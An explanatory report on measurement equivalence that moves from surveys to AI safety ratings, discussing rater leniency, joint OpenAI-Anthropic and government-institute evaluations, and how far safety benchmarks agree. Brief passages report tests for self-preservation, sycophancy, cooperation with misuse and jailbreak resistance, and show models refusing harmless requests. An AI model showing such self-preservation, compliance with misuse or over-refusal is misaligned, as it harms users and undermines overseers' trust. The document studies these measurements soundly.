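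Jungherr and colleagues used the single scale to study what predicts support, which requires only equal loadings, and described the country averages as approximate. That caution seems right. On the seven-point scale, Germany averaged 4.83, France 4.97 and Italy 5.00, so a small difference in intercepts could reorder them. The tests also leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses, who made up 28.5% of respondents in France and 6.6% in China.

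### Safety climate at a chemical company

Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how an organization handles safety. Companies measure it with surveys and often compare scores between groups of staff. Xu, Payne and Bergman (2018), in *The measurement equivalence of a safety climate measure across five faultlines*, tested whether such comparisons were valid in one company. They used seven-item surveys from 8,790 workers at 76 sites in 19 countries, and grouped the workers by national culture, survey language, rank, type of contract and workplace.

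For national culture, they split the countries into high and low groups on each of six dimensions, such as individualism. All six splits failed at the configural level, but only on one index, which measures how well the model fitted differences between sites. The CFI was acceptable, at .92 to .95. The six failures also shouldn't count as independent, because every split regrouped the same 19 countries.

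The scale passed at the configural level but not at the metric level across languages, across ranks, and between plants and research laboratories. Xu and colleagues had expected problems comparing ranks. Managers who report that management neglects safety are criticizing themselves, and managers know more than line workers about whether a site considers safety when it sets production rates. The study did not test these explanations.

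Only the comparison by contract type (the company's own employees, contractors working under its daily supervision, and independent contractors) passed at the scalar level. The evidence for that pass is weaker than the article suggests. Xu and colleagues write that three information criteria, which reward fit and penalize complexity, all favored equal intercepts, but in their table one of the three favored unequal intercepts (112,305 against 112,330 for equal intercepts, where lower is better). For language, rank and workplace, two criteria had likewise favored equal loadings and one had favored unequal loadings. The researchers chose unequal loadings in those cases because a likelihood-ratio test also favored them. They reported no such test for the intercepts of the contract groups.

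Workers at the same site tend to give similar answers, and the main analysis allowed for this. When Xu and colleagues ignored it, the contract comparison failed at the metric level, rank passed at that level, and national culture passed at the configural level.

Among countries with more than 200 respondents, average scores ranged only from 3.85 in Canada to 4.15 in Singapore on a five-point scale. A company that rewarded its Singapore managers for that lead could be rewarding a difference in how people use the scale. Xu and colleagues suggest that a company could set a standard for each group to meet instead of comparing the groups.

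### Approximate equivalence and alignment

When exact equality fails, researchers can test for partial equivalence, which drops the equality requirement only for the items that differ, or approximate equivalence, which lets every item differ a little. To test approximate equivalence, they use a Bayesian model that gives each difference between groups a prior distribution centered on zero with a small spread. A standard deviation of 0.1, for example, means that they expect about 95% of the differences to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) applied both tests to a scale of 19 human values across countries.

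The approximate method suits scales where many items differ slightly in both directions, so the differences roughly cancel out. It can't correct small differences that are all in the same direction. Similarly, the exact tests can't detect a bias that affects every item equally.

Alignment assumes instead that most items behave almost identically across groups and a few differ a lot. Researchers start from the configural model, which lets every group have its own loadings and intercepts. They then choose the groups' averages and spreads to minimize a loss function, a formula that measures the items' remaining differences across groups.

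The formula matters a great deal. In the earlier example, auditor B was 20 points too generous on privacy, and B's averages were higher than A's by 2 points on weapons, 3 on jailbreaks and 23 on privacy. The table shows two possible estimates of B's lead.

| Estimated lead of B's systems | Differences left over (weapons, jailbreaks, privacy) | Sum of differences to the power 0.25 | Sum of squared differences |
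|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit (correct) | 0, 0, 20 | 2.1 | 400 |
| 3.7 units | −5.5, −8.2, 11.8 | 5.1 | 236 |

The low power, 0.25, favors the correct answer because it penalizes one large difference less than several moderate ones, whereas squaring favors an answer that wrongly spreads B's generosity on privacy over all three items. Yang and Ma chose squares, even though 0.25 is the default in their software, because the default can bias the statistic they used to judge whether alignment had worked. Their aligned averages may therefore contain some of the bias that alignment is supposed to isolate.

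Even with the low power, alignment works only if most items are accurate. If B were also 20 points too generous on jailbreaks, that item would also show a 23-point gap. Alignment would then put B's systems 7.7 units ahead and flag the weapons item as the outlier, although it is the only accurate item of the three. Yang and Ma accepted an alignment only if fewer than 20% of the loadings or intercepts differed between countries.

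Partial equivalence can cope with far more non-equivalent items if researchers know which items to trust. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* compares parents' and adolescents' ratings of parenting. Its researchers let the intercepts of all but two of the autonomy-support items differ between the two groups. They cite a simulation in which unbiased conclusions were possible with up to 80% of items non-equivalent. However, they had to judge for themselves which items were sound, which the designers of a simulation already know.

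### The dispute over whether failure matters

Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers overstate the problem, and that a scale's links to outside criteria matter more than its equivalence. According to Yang and Ma's summary, Meuleman and colleagues replied in 2022 that non-equivalence can distort averages, rankings and associations in ways that are hard to distinguish from real differences between groups.

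The trust rankings give Welzel and colleagues some support, since alignment by itself barely changed the overall order. But an overall order can be mostly right even when some comparisons between individual countries are wrong. Suppose that measurement bias is unrelated to real trust and varies across countries with a tenth of its variance. Measured and real averages would still correlate at .95, yet two countries that truly differ by half a standard deviation would appear in the wrong order about 13% of the time. A researcher studying what correlates with trust across 68 countries could accept that much bias, but someone choosing between two countries might not.

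The argument from outside criteria is weaker, at least when the evidence comes from individuals. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* reports that the trust score correlated at .71 with confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. That is good evidence that the scale measures trust, but little evidence that a score of 3.6 means the same in Japan and Nigeria, because most of the variation in trust is between people in the same country. Similarly, adding 20 points to every score from auditor B would not change how well those scores predicted later incidents among B's own clients.

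Criteria measured at the level of whole countries or auditors would be more informative, but they can have the same bias as the ratings. If an auditor favored developers that document their systems well, and a regulator recorded fewer violations for those developers, the auditor's scores would predict the regulator's records even if documentation had no effect on safety.

Zheng's study supports Meuleman and colleagues' position better than the trust survey does. Correcting the authoritarianism scale narrowed the racial gap and strengthened the association between authoritarianism and policy attitudes. Non-equivalence can therefore make a group difference look too large and a correlation with an outside criterion look too weak.

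Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) go further than Welzel and colleagues and deny that valid comparison requires invariance at all. Their position is most convincing when the items define what people want to compare. A buyer who wants the best average result on three particular tests can compare the totals, even if one group of systems does unexpectedly well on one test. Removing that test might improve the statistical fit, but the total would no longer measure what the buyer wants to know. Yang and Ma's ranking has this problem because it omits scientists' competence and integrity, which are part of the measure of trust that Cologna and colleagues published.

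This defense assumes that everyone applies the items in the same way. The science survey's team had reason to doubt that, because the Polish word for science also means learning, the German word includes the humanities, and the Japanese word can suggest technology and engineering. To reduce the problem, the team defined science at the start of the questionnaire. If Germans still rated historians while Americans rated physicists, a gap between their scores would partly reflect how they understood the word rather than how much they trusted the same people.

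So the disagreement is partly about why an item behaves unexpectedly, and equivalence tests can't settle that. In the auditor example, B's systems might average 23 points more on privacy because they protect data that much better, in which case the gap belongs in the comparison. Or B might pass systems that leak part of a record, and then most of the gap should be left out. The item averages would be the same either way, so the buyer would have to look at how B graded the leaks.

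## How do these tests apply when organizations rate AI systems?

When organizations rate AI, systems take the place of survey respondents and raters take the place of the groups being compared. Equivalence is harder to test because raters usually write their own tests and may have no items in common. But two raters can test the same model on the same day, whereas each survey respondent belongs to only one group, such as managers or line workers.

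### Three designs

What anyone can learn from two sets of ratings depends on whether the raters shared a test, shared models or shared neither.

| Design | Example | What could explain a gap between two raters' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, different models | Developers each run one public benchmark on their own models | The models, or how each developer ran and graded the test |
| Different tests, same models | Two auditors run private tests on the same six models | The tests, or how each auditor ran and graded them |
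| Different tests, different models | Developers each write their own tests and run them on their own models | Any of these |

When developers use the same test, researchers can compare loadings and intercepts item by item, as they do with surveys. They will still miss a bias that affects every item equally, such as one developer giving its model more time to think on every question. When raters score the same models, a gap between their averages can't come from the models, so it measures how far apart the two scales are. When organizations have neither tests nor models in common, no statistical method can determine where a gap between their results comes from.

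### Why ratings with nothing in common can't be compared

Each rater's average has two parts:

average rating = true average of the systems + leniency of the rater

Leniency here covers anything about the rater that raises scores, including easy items and a forgiving grader. Subtracting auditor B's average from auditor A's gives

gap in ratings = true difference between the systems + difference in leniency

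Suppose A's systems average 70 and B's average 60. All of these explanations fit the ratings perfectly:

| True difference (A's systems minus B's) | Difference in leniency (A minus B) | Gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −15 | 25 | 10 |

The list is endless because adding any constant to the true level of all A's systems and subtracting it from A's leniency predicts exactly the same scores. Rating a thousand more systems would make the estimate of 10 more precise but wouldn't help divide it between true level and leniency.

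A researcher can get an answer by making assumptions. Suppose they expect the true difference and the difference in leniency to each be around zero, with a standard deviation of 5. A Bayesian analysis then splits the gap equally and puts the true difference at 5, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 12. If they instead assume a standard deviation of 10 for the difference in leniency, the same ratings give an estimate of 2.

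Leniency can easily be large enough to matter. In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. One test was SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions with no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 82.7 from the American institute, 77.5 from Singapore's and 73.3 from the British one. The American institute let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the British institute used basic instructions and no worked examples.

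Suppose the British institute had tested a different model and given it 80. That model would lead Llama by 6.7 points on the British scale, where Llama scored 73.3. Comparing the model's British score with Llama's American score of 82.7 would make Llama appear 2.7 points ahead.

On another test, a set of grade-school math problems, Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9 and the American institute scored it at 96.4, although both had used the same worked examples. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to limits on the length of the model's reasoning and to how their software extracted its answers. Singapore's score rose to 96.2. If each institute had tested a different model, they would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

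The correction above relies on a single shared model, so it assumes that the American method would add 9.4 points to the other model's score too. If better instructions helped Llama a lot and the other model very little, the correction would be wrong. Checking this would require a second shared model.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

The best-known case of shared models comes from the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Anthropic ran its own tests on the same four OpenAI models. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for misuse among the behaviors Anthropic looked for. The companies therefore shared models but used different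 tests. Both relaxed some safeguards outside their models, so the results describe the models rather than the products customers used.

The two companies' results differ most clearly on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI found that it resisted jailbreaks well, as did the larger o3, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also names o3 as the most robust, but puts o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 among the models that more often cooperated with misuse. Both companies tested the same model, so the results probably differ because the tests measured different things. OpenAI's jailbreak test disguised each forbidden question in about 20 ways, and a model can be good at spotting disguises but still cooperate with misuse too often.

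OpenAI warned that its results were not an "apples-to-apples" comparison. In a test of whether models put the system's instructions ahead of the user's, human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed those prompts to the other models. This puts the models that were originally attacked at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail 10% of all possible prompts, independently. If testers keep only the prompts that the first model fails, it will fail all of them, while the second will fail about 10%. The Claude models outperformed o3 on this test, as OpenAI had expected.

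Its automated grader had the opposite bias. On the jailbreak test, it often marked a response as harmful when the model had steered the user toward something legitimate instead of refusing. These errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI's staff attributed most of the Claude models' small deficit against o3 and o4-mini to the grader. OpenAI's leniency therefore varied with the model it was grading, so no one could correct for it by subtracting a single number. The exercise also produced a real case like the Zulu example above, in which the Claude models resisted some requests in Guarani, apparently because they hadn't understood them.

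The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the companies had nearly agreed to a new deal to test each other's models. In other 2026 projects, a single rater tested models from several developers. Anthropic (2026) ran the same simulations of misbehaving agents on models from six developers, including its own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. If a rater is equally lenient with every system it rates, its leniency doesn't affect how those systems compare. Equal treatment is harder to assume when the rater made one of the systems.

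### Joint tests by government institutes

The institutes' network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its second joint exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

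*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested agents in two parts. In the cybersecurity part, British, EU and Australian teams ran two open models on the same two sets of hacking tasks. They began with identical settings and ten attempts per task, then varied the settings one at a time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The researchers suspect the difference came from other sampling settings, which limited randomness in the second model only. Two raters who agree to use a temperature of 1.0 may therefore still favor one model.

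The other part tested two agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Human annotators and two judge models graded the results. Grading an agent in Korean or Kiswahili takes a fluent speaker, so different people presumably graded different languages. A gap in pass rates between two languages could then come from the agent or from the annotators. The judge models graded every language, so in principle they could link the annotators' grades across languages. But the developer of one judge claims support only for English, and the annotators could see the judges' verdicts as they worked, which probably made them agree with the judges more than they would have independently.

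In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the models they compare, but may change prompts and settings from model to model to find the best that each can do. This distinction between scoring and testing conditions is sensible, and it explains why neither the American nor the British score for Llama was a mistake. The Americans came closer to measuring what the model could do with help, while the British came closer to measuring what it does with little help. The guidance would be more useful for safety ratings if it also covered attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)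 says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

### Too few systems for factor analysis

Even with shared tests, there are far too few AI companies to use the factor models that researchers apply to surveys. Those models usually call for hundreds of respondents per group. There are about ten frontier AI companies, and the Future of Life Institute graded nine of them in July 2026. The institute remarked that Europe leads in regulation while Europe's top AI company came last on safety, but that comparison is based on one company, Mistral.

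The standard calculation can't be done with only nine companies. It requires inverting the table of covariances between indicators, which is possible only if there are more companies than indicators, and the Institute uses dozens of indicators. Simpler statistics can still be calculated, but they are very imprecise. If two raters' scores for nine companies correlate at .5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.25 to .87.

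Rating models instead of companies gives a larger sample, but models from the same developer share training data and methods, so they are not independent. Suppose ten developers each have four models, and the safety scores of models from the same developer correlate at 0.6. The 40 models then give as much information about the average score as about 14 independent models would, since 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.6) ≈ 14.

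In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) had more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, which was enough for factor analysis. Many were modified, merged or compressed copies of a few base models. The researchers call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes results look more precise than they are and biases them toward the largest model families.

Repeating a test doesn't add cases either. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) collected 258,097 answers to questionnaire items but weighted them to count as 25 cases, one for each model. A strict factor model fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of .528. The factors mostly reappeared when Contreras left out one developer's models at a time, but the verbosity factor changed substantially without OpenAI's four models.

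### Generalizability theory

Some methods have looser data requirements and suit small "crossed" designs, in which several raters score the same few systems. Generalizability theory uses these scores to estimate how much of the variation comes from the systems, how much from the raters, and how much from neither alone.

| System | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 69 | 62 | 72 |
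| 2 | 70 | 66 | 53 | 63 |
| 3 | 67 | 60 | 44 | 57 |
| 4 | 58 | 45 | 41 | 48 |
| Average | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |

All three raters rank the systems in the same order, but A averages 20 points more than C. System 1 averages 72 and A scores 10 points above the average rater, so A's expected score for System 1 is 82. The actual score is 85, which leaves 3 points unexplained. The unexplained variance is 12, which is the sum of the squares of all 12 such differences divided by the six degrees of freedom.

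The systems' averages have a variance of 102. Each average covers three raters, so leftover variation accounts for 12 / 3 = 4 of that, and differences between the systems account for the other 98. The raters' averages have a variance of 100. Each covers four systems, so differences between the raters account for 100 − 12 / 4 = 97.

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance that comes from the systems, and it depends on whether the same rater scored them all. If one rater scored every system, its leniency cancels out and the coefficient is 98 / (98 + 12) = .89. If each system had a different rater, leniency counts as error and the coefficient is 98 / (98 + 97 + 12) = .47. The same scores are therefore good enough for choosing between two systems that A rated, but poor evidence for choosing between one that A rated and one that C rated. Averaging the scores of three raters raises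 the coefficient to .96 when the same three score every system and to .73 when each system gets its own three.

These components correspond roughly to the levels of equivalence. Unequal intercepts increase the raters' variance, while the leftover variance includes the effects of unequal loadings, random error, and biases like that of OpenAI's grader. Testers can measure the random error separately by rerunning a model many times, which is difficult with people because they remember their earlier answers.

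The weakness is that there are only three raters, so the 95% interval for their variance, estimated at 97, runs from about 24 to 3,900. Hardy and colleagues had far more data when they applied this method to the leaderboard, where differences between the contributors who submitted models accounted for about 9% of the variance.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory estimates how much raters vary in general. To correct a particular rater's scores, researchers can use the many-facet Rasch model, which suits pass-or-fail items. It gives all items the same discrimination and adds a term for the rater:

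log-odds of passing = system's level − item's difficulty − rater's severity

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing. If a system is at level 2 and an item has difficulty 1, a rater of severity 0 gives a log-odds of 1, so the system passes 73% of the time. A rater of severity 1 gives a log-odds of 0, so it passes 50% of the time. The system and item are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the raters. If the stricter rater passes another system 62% of the time on this item, the model predicts that the more lenient rater will pass it 82% of the time.

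The model also works when raters use different tests, as long as they rate some of the same systems. It then can't separate a test's difficulty from the rater's severity, but a buyer who just wants to compare systems needs only their sum.

The model also doesn't require every rater to score every system. If raters A and B share one system and B and C share another, the model can compare A with C through B, with more uncertainty. But if A and B share systems only with each other, and C and D only with each other, the model again can't separate differences in severity between the two pairs of raters from differences in level between their systems. Adding 1 to the severity of A and B, and 1 to the level of every system they score, leaves every prediction unchanged.

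The main assumption is that a rater is equally severe toward every system. OpenAI's grader violated this assumption. If raters have scored enough of the same systems, researchers can check whether the scores that the statistical model predicts badly are concentrated among one developer's systems.

### The multitrait-multimethod comparison

Neither method is much use if the raters measure different properties. The multitrait-multimethod comparison checks whether they measure the same ones by having at least two raters or methods each score at least two properties of the same systems. Suppose auditors A and B both score jailbreak resistance and privacy. If the scores measure those properties, A's jailbreak scores should correlate more strongly with B's jailbreak scores than with A's own privacy scores. If A's jailbreak and privacy scores correlate at .8 but the two auditors' jailbreak scores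 correlate at only .2, the scores mostly reflect the auditors' scoring habits.

Contreras's study has this structure, with five traits and three methods. Contreras started from a problem with giving human questionnaires to language models. Besides the weak loadings that Sühr and colleagues found for GPT-4, Contreras lists studies in which models tended to agree with any statement, gave socially desirable answers and failed to reproduce the five-factor structure of human personality. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which tests of sexism, racism and morality also did not transfer to language models, because the scores did not match the models' behavior in tasks.

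Similar average scores don't show that a personality test measures the same thing in a model as in people. Personality tests word about half their items in reverse, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything scores 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Sühr and colleagues report that human averages in one reference sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so this model's average would fall within the human range.

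These failures may come from using human traits or from asking models about themselves. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about language model behaviors, such as refusing too much or adding unwanted disclaimers, and found five traits in the models' answers. Three language models then rated the same traits in 2,500 responses that the tested models gave to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of those responses.

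| Methods compared | Average correlation across the five traits |
|---|---|
| Model's description of itself, and human ratings | .09 |
| Model's description of itself, and ratings by language models | .13 |
| Human ratings, and ratings by language models | .51 |

People and language models broadly agreed about how the 25 models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves bore little relation to those ratings. For guardedness, the trait closest to a safety property, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was −.14. The questionnaire had still passed the usual checks of internal consistency, with reliabilities of at least .93. Replacing the human traits had not fixed the mismatch, which suggests that the problem is self-description itself.

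Responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with a user, was an exception to the table's pattern. Models' self-descriptions on this trait correlated at .53 with the language models' ratings but only .18 with people's, although those two sets of ratings correlated at .59 with each other. With 25 models, the difference between .53 and .18 was barely significant (p = .04). If it is real, a rater that checked self-descriptions only against other language models' ratings would have found good agreement and missed their weak match with people's ratings.

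## Do safety benchmarks from different makers measure the same thing?

Safety benchmarks from different makers often measure different things, even when the makers use the same word for what they test. Two benchmarks that measure the same property have configural equivalence, the lowest of the four levels. When the benchmarks share no prompts, researchers check for this by running many models on both and seeing whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. If they don't, and random error isn't the reason, the two scores measure different properties, and no conversion between their scales will make them comparable.

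### Eight benchmarks, more than one factor

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 chat models. The two senior authors work at the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave every chat model one estimated ability per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations among the eight sets of abilities, using the 134 chat models with a usable grade on every item.

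One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. One factor should have fitted well if all eight benchmarks measured a single property, but it fitted very badly, with an RMSEA of .32 (researchers usually want less than .06). Two factors gave a CFI of .88, below the usual minimum of .95, and three gave .97.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Grading method | Factor |
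|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Similarity measure | Truthfulness |
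| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests whose harm depends on context | Phrase matching | Contextual harm |

There is strong evidence for a second factor but mixed evidence for a third. A standard test compares the factors with those found in random data. One version of this test supported three factors, while another supported two. A separate analysis of the individual items supported two factors on one criterion and showed a modest further gain from a third on another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are therefore confident only that there are at least two factors.

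The factors also match the grading methods in the table exactly, so some of the grouping may come from the graders. AdvBench consists of plainly harmful requests, so grading by phrase matching is a better explanation for its place beside a health benchmark than the factor name "contextual harm". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their factor names summarize patterns in the data and are not validated constructs.

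Language models graded all four benchmarks in the first factor, so grading can't explain the split among them. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at .89, but both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−.67 to −.77). Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

### What this does to a single safety score

An average of safety benchmarks can rise because a model has started refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 70% of the harmful requests on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and answers 80% of the harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 73.3. If its developer makes it stricter, so that it refuses 90% of the harmful requests but answers only 55% of the harmless ones, the average rises to 78.3. If the rater had used only one of the two refusal benchmarks, the average would have fallen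 from 75 to 72.5. Whether the stricter model scores higher therefore depends on how many similar benchmarks the rater included.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well the benchmarks in several such averages agreed. Across all eight benchmarks, the mean correlation between pairs was only .10. Among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, it was −.18, but it rose to .78 when the researchers reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard so that refusing a harmless request raised the score. The reversed version is much more consistent, but it measures strictness, so a model that refused everything would get the top score.

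The parts of a score don't always have to correlate for the score to be useful. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, adds up five signs because doctors care about all five. A safety score can likewise combine how well a model refuses harmful requests with how well it answers harmless ones, but its makers then have to justify the weight they give each.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis's Safety Index combines five tests: the company's own versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and its own test of whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals.

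The company's index includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. It gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones because it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. That is reasonable for those harms, but the exact weight can change which model ranks first. Suppose model X refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model Y refuses 85% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much as answers in an ordinary weighted average, Y scores 88.3 and X scores 86.7. If they count three times as much, X scores 88.8 and Y scores 87.5. A school whose pupils ask mostly harmless questions might want to give refusals less weight than a government agency worried about weapons would.

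The index compares proprietary models with their filters to open-weight models without filters, because that is how an attacker would encounter them. This is the right comparison for an agency that wants to know which models are easiest to misuse.

A score that includes the effect of filters is less useful for judging how well developers trained their models to refuse. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of harmful requests on their own, and a filter blocks half of the harmful replies that one of them still gives. The filtered model scores 90% and the other 80%, although both are equally good at refusing. Subtracting ten points from every proprietary model's score would not correct for this, because the same filter would add 30 points to a model that refuses only 40% on its own. A filter may also block some harmless requests, which would lower the part of the score that measures how models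 handle them.

Artificial Analysis also charts open-weight models separately. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter should rely on that chart, because every model in it was tested without a filter.

### Benchmarks with the same label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks agree more when their makers set out to measure the same thing. They used 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. They gave each benchmark a label, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, based on its makers' description, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label ranked the models in the same order.

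Safety benchmarks from different makers often didn't measure the same thing, whereas benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge usually did. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative.

Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a label did. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free responses that had to match a set answer, and free responses graded by a language model. In a regression predicting the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, sharing a format had a coefficient of .275 and sharing a label .138. When they reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the one for label fell to about zero. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models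 more similarly to other multiple-choice benchmarks than to the free-response refusal benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues found the same thing with bias. The gender and race parts of a single benchmark agreed with each other more closely than two different benchmarks of gender bias did. If gender bias were a consistent property of a model, the reverse should be true.

Two benchmarks can agree weakly even when they measure the same property. If nearly every model scores close to the maximum, small errors can change the ranking. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models scored above .95 on a set of prompts called Anthropic Red Team. Desai and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping four benchmarks on which the best model was barely ahead of the median model. They also used broad labels, so two benchmarks labeled as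 measuring refusal could reasonably cover different harms. Spagliardi and colleagues call validity across safety benchmarks "ill-posed" because the benchmarks target different harms rather than one underlying ability. On that view, weak agreement isn't a fault in the benchmarks, but raters still can't treat the scores as interchangeable.

### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

A benchmark normally has its own prompts and its own grading method, so comparing whole benchmarks can't show which of the two causes a disagreement. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks whose makers had all taken their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its scorer, meaning the grading model together with its instructions, scale and cutoff. They then tested all 25 combinations of prompts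 and scorers on 13 open models.

Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers. The table shows the results for the prompts from ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What counts against an answer | Share of the same answers called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Giving any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Not refusing, and being specific and convincing | About 45% |
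| HarmEval | Raising an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Complying in a way that violates policy (at least 4 on a scale of 1 to 5) | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Containing specific harmful details | About 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also rated nearly everything unsafe when it was used on the other benchmarks' prompts. A scorer like that can't show differences between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the analyses that depend on those differences.

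Changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts. The share of unsafe answers had a median standard deviation of .155 across scorers with the prompts held fixed, and .099 across sets of prompts with the scorer held fixed. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models, and a one-sided test gave a borderline p-value of .05. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the result suggestive. The gap was narrower for the four standard chat models than for the modified ones, so it may be smaller for the models most people use.

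JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most stable results across sets of prompts, with an average standard deviation of .056. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to its strict standard. Some of the stability may arise because a scorer that rarely rates answers unsafe produces scores that can't vary much. Scorers disagreed most about answers to HarmEval's prompts, which its makers had filtered for toxic wording. They disagreed least about answers to prompts from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, whose makers had chosen requests that a model could specifically fulfill.

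The researchers also compared rankings, which stay the same if one benchmark scores every model more harshly. Models at the top and bottom kept nearly the same rank across benchmarks. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The models in between moved much more. One model trained further on financial text shifted by nine places, and a medical model and another financial model shifted by six each. A buyer can therefore rely on these benchmarks to identify a model without safeguards, but not to choose between two ordinary ones.

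Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell used the multitrait-multimethod comparison, treating categories of harm as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. A category passes if its first correlation in the table is higher than its second.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | .842 | .813 | +.029 |
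| Adult content | .849 | .843 | +.006 |
| Physical harm | .803 | .797 | +.006 |
| Economic harm | .812 | .809 | +.003 |
| Illegal activity | .778 | .804 | −.026 |
| Malware | .782 | .809 | −.027 |
| Financial advice | .630 | .659 | −.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | .387 | .719 | −.332 |
| Political campaigning | .372 | .759 | −.387 |
| Privacy | .290 | .685 | −.395 |

Four categories pass, three of them by less than .01. With 13 models, swapping two neighbors in otherwise identical rankings lowers the correlation by about .005. The figures here vary less than that because they are averages over several pairs, but the order of the first seven rows still means little. The large gap between those rows and the last three is much less likely to be noise.

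The disputed answers help to explain the gap. For questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information, some scorers penalized any substantial explanation, while others penalized only usable instructions. Makers apparently agree more on what counts as a harmful answer about fraud. Artificial Analysis left data privacy out of the first version of its index because the right response depends so much on context, and these results support that decision.

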